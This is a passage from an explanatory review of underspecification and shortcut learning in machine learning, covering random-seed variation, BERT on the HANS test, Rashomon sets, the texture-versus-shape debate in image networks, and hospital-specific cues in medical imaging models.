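| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

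With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 models would typically differ by about 11 points in accuracy on pixelated images. Held-out accuracy did little to identify the better models. Its correlation with stress-test accuracy on the corruptions was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, also compatible with zero, and 0.47 for BiT, so held-out accuracy was somewhat informative for BiT.

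Pixelation lowered the mean accuracy of the ResNet-50s in the table by about 56 points, many times the difference between seeds, so most of that failure is common to all 50 models. D'Amour and colleagues describe changing the seed as a conservative probe, because it reaches only a small part of F*. Changing the optimizer, the learning rate or the initialization scheme might reveal much more.

### Separating real differences from sampling noise

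Scores would vary somewhat between seeds even if all the models were equally good. Each run gets a slightly different set of borderline images right, and on a finite test set these differences don't fully cancel out. Jordan (2023) measured this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage was luck.

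Jordan also derived a way to subtract the luck. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. If errors on different examples are independent, chance alone produces a variance of (1/n²)·Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the test score. Apart from a factor of n/(n − 1), the variance in true accuracy is whatever remains:

true variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²)·Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation between seeds was 0.149 points, of which chance accounted for 0.145, leaving a true standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points. For a thousand ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the true standard deviation was similar, at 0.034 points. It was 0.257 points when the same networks were tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings. Variation between seeds was therefore mostly noise on in-distribution images, but it far exceeded noise after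 a distribution shift. Jordan does not explain this difference.

The same reasoning applies to the ResNet-50 results. The chance term can't exceed p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average error rate. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points on ordinary photographs and 0.18 on pixelated ones. It could therefore explain all of the observed 0.1 on ordinary photographs, but only a small part of the 2.4 on pixelated ones.

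The evidence is less clear-cut on ObjectNet, where D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to compare the spread between models with what they would expect if errors fell at random among them. Under that assumption, the probability of a spread as large as the observed one was 0.002 for ResNet-50 and less than 0.001 for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet, the probabilities were 0.203 and 0.474, so the spread there was consistent with chance.

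### Medical models

One of the medical systems D'Amour and colleagues examined detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times from different random starting weights and tested the ten models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between the models on these images than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was to be expected because the new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set. They therefore compared the two spreads with a z-test that accounts for sample size, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

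Two of the ten models also differed in calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Their calibration curves were nearly identical for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. At a clinic using the new camera, the same risk score could therefore correspond to different actual risks depending on which seed the developer used.

The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Across ten models, accuracy on particular skin types varied more than overall accuracy did. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups produce by chance, and only one of the four types they checked varied significantly more than that (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests isn't surprising, and they call the analysis exploratory.

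Underspecification can occur even in linear models. Genetic risk scores, for example, are usually linear models that add up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers commonly group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The choice of variant hardly matters within the training population, but a variant that is usually inherited with the causal one in that population may not be in another. D'Amour and colleagues used data from a mostly British population to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from the clusters. All the scores performed similarly on held-out British data. Their performance varied far more on people outside that group, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than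 random choice on the British data and no better on the other group.

In the last medical case, a model predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The timing of a blood test reflects both the patient's condition and staff routines, which differ between hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, five seeds for each of three network designs, on records from a dataset of 703,782 patients. On a 100-point measure of performance, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models performed worse, and their scores differed more. Two versions that differed only in seed changed their decisions in different numbers of cases, and mostly for different patients or at different times.

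The researchers could also check which kind of failure they had. A model trained without the time of day did equally well on held-out records, so the reliance on the time of day was underspecified. But the timing and choice of tests carry some medical information, so not every change in a prediction was a mistake.

### BERT and the HANS test

The widest variation between seeds appears in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for this task. Every run began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

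They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to expose three shortcuts. The first, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". The second is to assume that a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The third is to assume that a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Each shortcut gives the right answer on some HANS examples and the wrong answer on others. Guessing scores 50%, and a model that always follows a shortcut scores 0% on the examples where that shortcut fails.

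On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On the HANS examples that contradict lexical overlap, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The five types of sentence in that category behaved very differently:

| How the second sentence misuses the first | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
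| Swaps subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misreads a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Misreads a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Turns two joined objects into subject and object | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Misreads a passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All 100 models failed on passives, but the random seed determined how each one handled swapped subjects and objects. A developer who trained a single model and tested it only on swaps could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it has partly learned to use it.

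McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally good minima, and that small random differences determine which one the network reaches. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later examined the same 100 models and found that those that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lay in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of weight space with higher loss between them.

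Those 100 runs all used the same pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues instead pretrained a larger BERT from five different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Some pretrained versions led to consistently better or worse results on the stress tests, so the pretraining seed mattered too. The rank correlation between held-out MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, but it was about 0.4 for tests with added spelling errors, so held-out accuracy predicted some stress-test results better than others. Results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated with each other, so a model chosen for passing one may well fail another.

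In models fine-tuned from the same five pretrained versions, the seed also affected how closely predictions followed gender stereotypes. On a task that scores the similarity of two sentences, D'Amour and colleagues compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and repeated this for many occupations. They then measured how strongly the difference in scores correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US labor statistics. Across 100 fine-tuned models, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. On both tasks, test performance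 was only weakly related to the gender correlation.

### Seed variation in newer language models

BERT is small and old by current standards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because training a large model repeatedly is expensive. The available measurements suggest that pretraining is fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and finds language modeling largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 between runs.

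Models with equal loss can still make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to the next word or word fragment. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so average stability figures may hide variation where training data is sparse.

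Fine-tuning has produced clearer evidence of underspecification. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, using six seeds and 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. On held-out audiobooks, the percentage of words the system got wrong varied by 0.04 points between seeds. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the held-out audiobooks did worst. Across three runs of an 8-billion-parameter version, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. All the runs started from identical weights, so the differences came from the order of the data and other randomness during training.

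Ginjala and colleagues checked for sampling noise by enlarging their test of different accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The confidence interval for a single model's gap between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. Sampling noise would have shrunk with the larger test set, so the differences between seeds were real. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a fine-tuned text model, where variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

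In the speech experiments, more training data sometimes reduced the effect of the random seed and sometimes increased it. Expanding the data from 460 to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the seed's effect on most measures of fairness between groups. Expanding it from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased that effect, as did training for three passes over the data instead of one. The experiments cover one family of models in English, well below the scale of the largest current systems.

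### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that many models can fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Breiman was concerned that when several models predict equally well but imply different explanations of what produced the data, a researcher can't trust the explanation implied by any one of them.

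Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all models in a class whose expected loss is within ε of a reference model's. This set is essentially F*. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by dividing its loss after scrambling that feature by its ordinary loss, and then find the lowest and highest reliance of any model in the set. In the example of cows and camels, scrambling the backgrounds raises the background model's error from 5% to 50%, so its reliance on the background is 10. The animal model's error stays at 5%, so its reliance is 1. Both models belong to the set, so reliance on the background ranges at least from 1 to 10. Good held-out performance does not show where in that range a given model falls.

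*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures how much individual predictions vary among models of nearly equal accuracy. It defines discrepancy as the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer replaced the chosen model with one of these competing models. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of them. In a toy dataset of 100 points, four linear classifiers are each wrong on a different 25 points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, but every point has one classifier that disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%. In a real dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed over 17% of the best model's predictions, and 44% of people had a prediction that depended on the choice of model.

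Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two models with 5% error can disagree on at most 10% of in-distribution inputs. If the animal and background models make independent errors, they disagree on 9.5% of these inputs. When the pairing of animals and backgrounds is reversed, they disagree on about 90% of inputs. High held-out accuracy therefore ensures that models agree on most in-distribution inputs, but not necessarily on others.

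This is the main difference between underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues use the term, and the older ideas of Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity. Work on those ideas mostly compares models on data like the training data, where accurate models can't differ very much. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses "multiplicity" more broadly, for any difference in behavior across a Rashomon set that matters in context, and found that 35% of the papers it reviewed studied conflicting predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of good models, how often their predictions conflict, and whether they use different features to reach the same prediction. The last is the most relevant to shortcuts, because models that agree on every in-distribution input while using different features can disagree when the inputs change.

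### Training models to differ

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately trained sets of models to differ, because changing the seed explores so little of F*. They added a penalty to the usual loss whenever two models responded to the same small changes in an input. Used alone, this penalty mostly produced models that relied on a few isolated pixels, so they added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. If several models can keep both penalties low and still predict well, the task is underspecified.

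In one experiment, researchers trained models on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the pictures was enough to determine the label. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched the label and the others were random. Ordinary training produced models that scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit was the reliable picture and about 50%, no better than guessing, for the other three. The researchers also trained eight models to differ from one another, then trained each further on the parts of the image it relied on. The best of these models for each picture scored 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, close to the scores of networks trained directly on the kind of data used in each test. The network could therefore learn each of the four rules, but ordinary training had found only the easiest.

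The method also worked on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model must detect tumors in samples from hospitals it was not trained on. Teney and colleagues kept the features of a trained network fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy on the test hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of 12 classifiers trained to differ from one another reached 82.5%. A developer who ran only the ordinary training with several seeds would have seen stable results and might have concluded that the task was well specified.

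However, to get the 82.5%, Teney and colleagues picked the model using labeled images from the test hospital. Held-out accuracy on the training hospitals didn't correlate with accuracy on the new one, and the models that did best on one unfamiliar hospital were usually not the best on another. ID and OOD accuracy often rise together across models of differing quality, but this can't be used to rank models with the same ID accuracy. They could be ranked by their accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images (fewer than 1,000), which had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test set.

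## Texture, background and hospital cues in image models

In the collage experiment, the researchers knew which rules a network could learn because they had built the images. With ordinary photographs they don't know this in advance, so they change one property of an image, called a cue, or make two cues conflict, and see how the network's answers change. The longest dispute in this work is over whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as fur or brick.

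### The cue-conflict experiment

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and were then the standard design for image recognition. One CNN, ResNet-50, classified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions.

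The full test had 1,280 such images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category, having been told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The researchers used only source pictures that all four networks had labeled correctly before the repainting, so a network that failed to label the repainted cat as a cat had recognized it in the original photograph.

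They summarized the answers in a score called shape bias:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape is the number of images labeled by their shape, and n_texture is the number labeled by their texture. The calculation excludes answers that match neither.

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
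| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

### Why the ImageNet test did not reveal it

ImageNet's held-out photographs have the same textures as its training photographs, so a network can score well on them without using an object's overall shape. Brendel and Bethge tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process an image as separate small patches and can't use the relations between distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to hold an animal's outline, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

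They then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local patterns no longer predicted the label. The same kind of BagNet reached only 10.0% on this Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, again counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses.

| Training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
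|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs mostly failed once the textures changed. Training on repainted images produced a network that worked on both kinds of image and had a shape bias of 81%. Both networks were ResNet-50s, so the architecture can use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to make it do so.

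This comparison is better evidence of a shortcut than the elephant-skinned cat, whose correct label is debatable, because a repainted lemur is still a lemur. It also shows that giving up texture lowered accuracy by about 16 points on ordinary, clear photographs like ImageNet's. Counting only the top answer, the network trained on repainted images got 60.2% of them right, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

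The network with more shape bias was also more robust to almost every distortion the researchers tried, including noise and changes of contrast, though it did worse on blurred images. Shape bias may not explain the improvement, because training on thousands of painting styles changes other things about the network too. Earlier work reviewed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suggests that stylized images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

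### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute the cue-conflict result itself. Style transfer carries over color and pieces of outline along with texture. The transferred style also covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies one region, so a network that adds up local evidence across the image will find more evidence for the texture. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them toward shape.

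They also object that a network can prefer one of two conflicting cues without relying on it. It might follow the more conspicuous cue when the two disagree, yet do well on normal photographs without that cue. To measure reliance, they damaged one cue at a time and recorded the share of its original accuracy that a network kept. They cut images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape (the overall layout of an object), and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape (the contours of its parts). To suppress texture, they used a filter designed to smooth fine detail while preserving edges.

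A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 83% with global shape suppressed, but only 28% with local shape suppressed. Twenty people tested on 16 image categories under the same conditions also lost the most accuracy when local shape was suppressed, but they still kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

The drop to 28% is strong evidence that the network relies on more than texture. Each tile in the finer grid is about 37 pixels wide and still shows the original texture, such as fur or brick, so a network that used only texture should have kept most of its accuracy.

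The 80% is weaker evidence that texture matters little, because the filter didn't remove all the texture. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations on 800 images, measuring texture by fine detail and shape by edges. Nearly the same filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left all of the texture and about 18% of the shape. The comparison is therefore between removing about half the texture and removing about four fifths of the shape, and the shuffle also adds false edges where tiles meet. Most of the test photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may well contain more cues than a model needs to classify them.

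Training also made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was removed, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%. These figures are closer to the human figure, but they don't show that the networks used the same strategy as people, because a network can also keep more of its accuracy by making better use of the remaining texture.

### Problems with the shape-bias score

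Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, accept that setting cues against each other is useful but find faults in both the images and the score. If repainting preserved an object's shape, networks that do well on silhouettes should also tend to recognize the shapes in repainted images. Kim and colleagues found that performance on those shapes instead tracked performance on edge drawings, so the images mainly test local contours. The balance between shape and texture also varies from image to image. In a keyboard repainted with elephant skin, for example, the keyboard is hard to see.

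People also have trouble with these images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name the shape or the texture and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. When a network and a person give different answers for one of these images, the person may have been unable to make out the texture.

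The main weakness of the shape bias score is that it is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gets worse at recognizing textures but no better at recognizing shapes. A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognizes the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image, but the test allows only cats and dogs, its answer is counted as "cat". Kim and colleagues report that CNNs trained on ImageNet identified the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when all labels were allowed. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, for the same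 networks and images. Here the restriction made the preference for texture look weaker, so correcting this fault strengthens the original finding.

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images of clearly recognizable shapes and textures in 20 categories. Human agreement rose to 0.98 on shapes and 0.80 on textures. Kim and colleagues score each cue separately, by where the correct label falls in the network's ranking of labels. An image scores 1 if the correct label is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and the scores are averaged over the images. A network that is poor at both cues therefore no longer looks the same as one that is good at both. On these images, ImageNet-trained CNNs ranked the correct label first for 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. This gap partly depends on the choice of categories, because Kim and colleagues picked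 ones with an especially distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or texture, such as strawberries.

Networks and people can have similar shape-bias ratios even when people recognize far more shapes and textures. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, tested five top-performing networks on objects that had an outline and a conflicting texture but no shading. On average, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape bias of 56%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%, which gives 61%. The experimenters told people which cue to name but let the networks answer freely, so the human ratio doesn't measure a preference. The difference in instructions can't explain the networks' lower accuracy, though, because their correct shape and texture answers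 together made up only about 61% of trials, well below the human score for shape alone.

### Global shape in newer networks

Geirhos and colleagues were right that CNNs could score well on ImageNet with little use of an object's overall form, and this part of their claim has held up best. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, also from 2018, had already separated local from global shape. It found that CNNs could encode short edges and the relations between neighboring ones, but seemed insensitive to how these fit together into a whole. Both results from the shuffled photographs agree with this: a ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when small tiles broke up the contours, but little when large tiles broke up the layout. "Texture" was too narrow a name for what these networks used, because it left out local contours.

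However, the shuffling results alone don't distinguish networks from people. People also kept most of their accuracy when the experimenters disrupted global shape, because a photograph offers many other clues. A clearer test is to show only the object's outline and compare how well people and networks can name it.

In an iScience study described in Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed a texture without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which keeps its details but destroys the single large contour. None of the networks matched the human pattern across all conditions, and they consistently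 did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions altered pictures that AI models mistook for crossword puzzles, one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that the silhouettes in their tests are also unusual images for a network trained on photographs. Some of the gap may come from this unfamiliarity and not from an inability to use outlines. But people rarely see silhouettes of cats either, and a network that represents a cat's outline well ought to be able to recognize one.

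Researchers disagree about whether training can fix the weakness. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that more data or augmentation won't fix it because it comes from the feed-forward architecture of CNNs. In a feed-forward network, information passes through the layers once, in one direction. A ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when only its training data changed, which is evidence against Kayyam's claim. The claim is easier to defend for global shape, where no training method in the iScience comparison closed the gap.

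*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) gives some reason to expect improvement from training. It compared recognition of objects drawn as short line segments, whose directions hint at how they join, with recognition of the same objects drawn as dots. Models trained on more data gained more from the directions, and those that gained more were more accurate and robust. Models trained to join contours developed a stronger shape bias than models trained to favor shape. The results suggest that the human ability to join fragments may be learnable from large amounts of data, without a built-in mechanism.

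Shape isn't the intended feature in every task. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their measurements in other fields, models for medical images depended most on color, and models for satellite images relied on texture more than ordinary image classifiers did. Pathologists also look at the color and texture of stained tissue. In these fields, the more serious spurious features often come from the place where the image was taken rather than from the object itself.

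### Animals at new camera locations

Beery and colleagues' wildlife cameras provide a simple example. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, and some species visit it more than others, so the scenery can help predict the animal. The classifier's error rate was 19% at familiar cameras and 41% at new ones.

That increase alone doesn't show that the classifier used the scenery. Beery and colleagues also trained and tested a classifier on images cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. Its error was about 8% at familiar cameras and 20% at new ones. Cropping cut the gap from 22 points to about 11, as we would expect if scenery had contributed, but the error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones.

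Something inside the box must therefore differ between locations. Part of the ground is still visible there, and the angle, distance and lighting vary from camera to camera. Even a classifier that relied only on the animal could fail if its training images included no coyotes photographed from above. Removing background cues wouldn't fix that failure, which would come from too little variety in the training images.

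### Pneumonia detectors that recognized the hospital

In medical imaging, a model can rely on cues to the hospital, just as it can rely on cues to the camera. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They trained a CNN on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept those from a hospital network in Indiana for an external test. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

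They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC of the model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

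The model did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one separately. This can happen because knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73% chance that the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model that always scores Mount Sinai's X-rays higher ranks all of these pairs correctly, even if it uses no information about the lungs.

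In another 18% of pairs, both X-rays come from Mount Sinai, and in 7% both come from NIH. Suppose the model ranks these as well as it did in the separate tests, and gets wrong the remaining 2%, where the sick patient is at NIH and the healthy one at Mount Sinai. Its AUC on the combined set would be:

0.73 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.93

Zech and colleagues measured this score. As a check, they sorted the X-rays by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

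The arithmetic shows that the model could have got its score by recognizing the hospital, but not that it did. Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to name the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of X-rays from both hospitals. The images therefore contained information that identified the hospital, for example in the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to indicate left and right, though a pneumonia model may not have used it.

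The researchers got better evidence by changing the training data. They drew some samples from Mount Sinai and NIH in which pneumonia was equally common at both, and others in which it was ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as in its internal test. With a tenfold difference, its internal score rose but its performance in Indiana didn't improve. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so the model must have been using something about the hospital. The experiment doesn't identify which mark or image property the model used.

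Pooling the Mount Sinai and NIH data probably didn't make the model worse at detecting pneumonia in a new place. The pooled model's AUC fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana, but models trained on Mount Sinai or NIH alone had lower AUCs there, 0.756 and 0.725. These comparisons are imprecise because Indiana had only about 40 pneumonia cases. Pooling raised the internal score through comparisons between hospitals, which a doctor in Indiana never has to make.

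### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers building COVID-19 detectors often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so the collection predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such a dataset, in which the X-rays of uninfected people came from the NIH. The networks had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images from the same collections and about 0.70 on images from other hospitals.

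To find the cues, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the text markers in its corners, as well as the lungs. The researchers also trained a generative network to make uninfected X-rays look infected, and vice versa, and some of its changes were to those same markers.

A saliency map is only suggestive evidence of what a network uses, because a highlighted region can contain several features and different mapping methods can disagree. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the X-rays. When they swapped text markers between images from the two collections, or moved the shoulders, the network's estimate of COVID-19 changed even though the lungs had not. This proves that the network used those cues in the images they edited.

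Testing at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut. Patients too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken in bed, which changes their posture and the direction of the beam. A model that detected bedside X-rays instead of infection could do well at every hospital with this practice. It would miss an infection in a mildly ill patient who could stand, and report one in an uninfected patient in bed with a broken hip.

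### Ink around skin lesions

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) directly tested the effect of the surgical ink in D'Amour and colleagues' example of a structural failure. Their study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance…*, used a commercial classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and images of 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles. The classifier assessed each lesion without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out.

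| Version of the image | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

Because the lesions were the same in each row, differences between patients or hospitals can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. Heat maps also pointed to the ink, but the counts would be convincing without them. Cropping reduced false alarms below the number for unmarked images, so other things around a lesion may affect the classifier too, or it may work better when the lesion fills more of the frame.

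The AUC would have been a much weaker warning, since it fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Every lesion in the second set had ink, and a cue that raises all scores together leaves their order mostly unchanged. The harm arose because the scores rose while the threshold for reporting a suspected melanoma stayed fixed. In the pneumonia study, the hospital cue likewise did not help rank the X-rays from Indiana, which all came from the same network. If Winkler and colleagues had mixed inked moles with unmarked melanomas, the AUC would probably have fallen further.

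### Site signatures in recent medical models

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. It is implausible that a knee shows these habits directly. The predictions were tied to other variables detectable in the images, which the researchers found they couldn't simply remove by preprocessing. An above-chance score on held-out data is therefore poor evidence that a disease leaves a visible trace, unless the researcher has ruled out differences in who was imaged and where.

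Pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves recognizable differences in their slides. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten models pretrained on large collections of tissue images. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings. De Jong and colleagues compared how strongly the embeddings grouped images by biology, such as cancer type, and by medical center. Only one model grouped images more strongly by biology than by medical center, and the difference was slight.

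To check whether this affected diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues looked at the mistakes of classifiers built on the embeddings. Misclassified images tended to get the label of another kind of cancer from the same center. This links the signature to particular wrong answers, which a fall in average accuracy at a new hospital could not have done. However, they did not test whether changing the stain on a slide would change the diagnosis.

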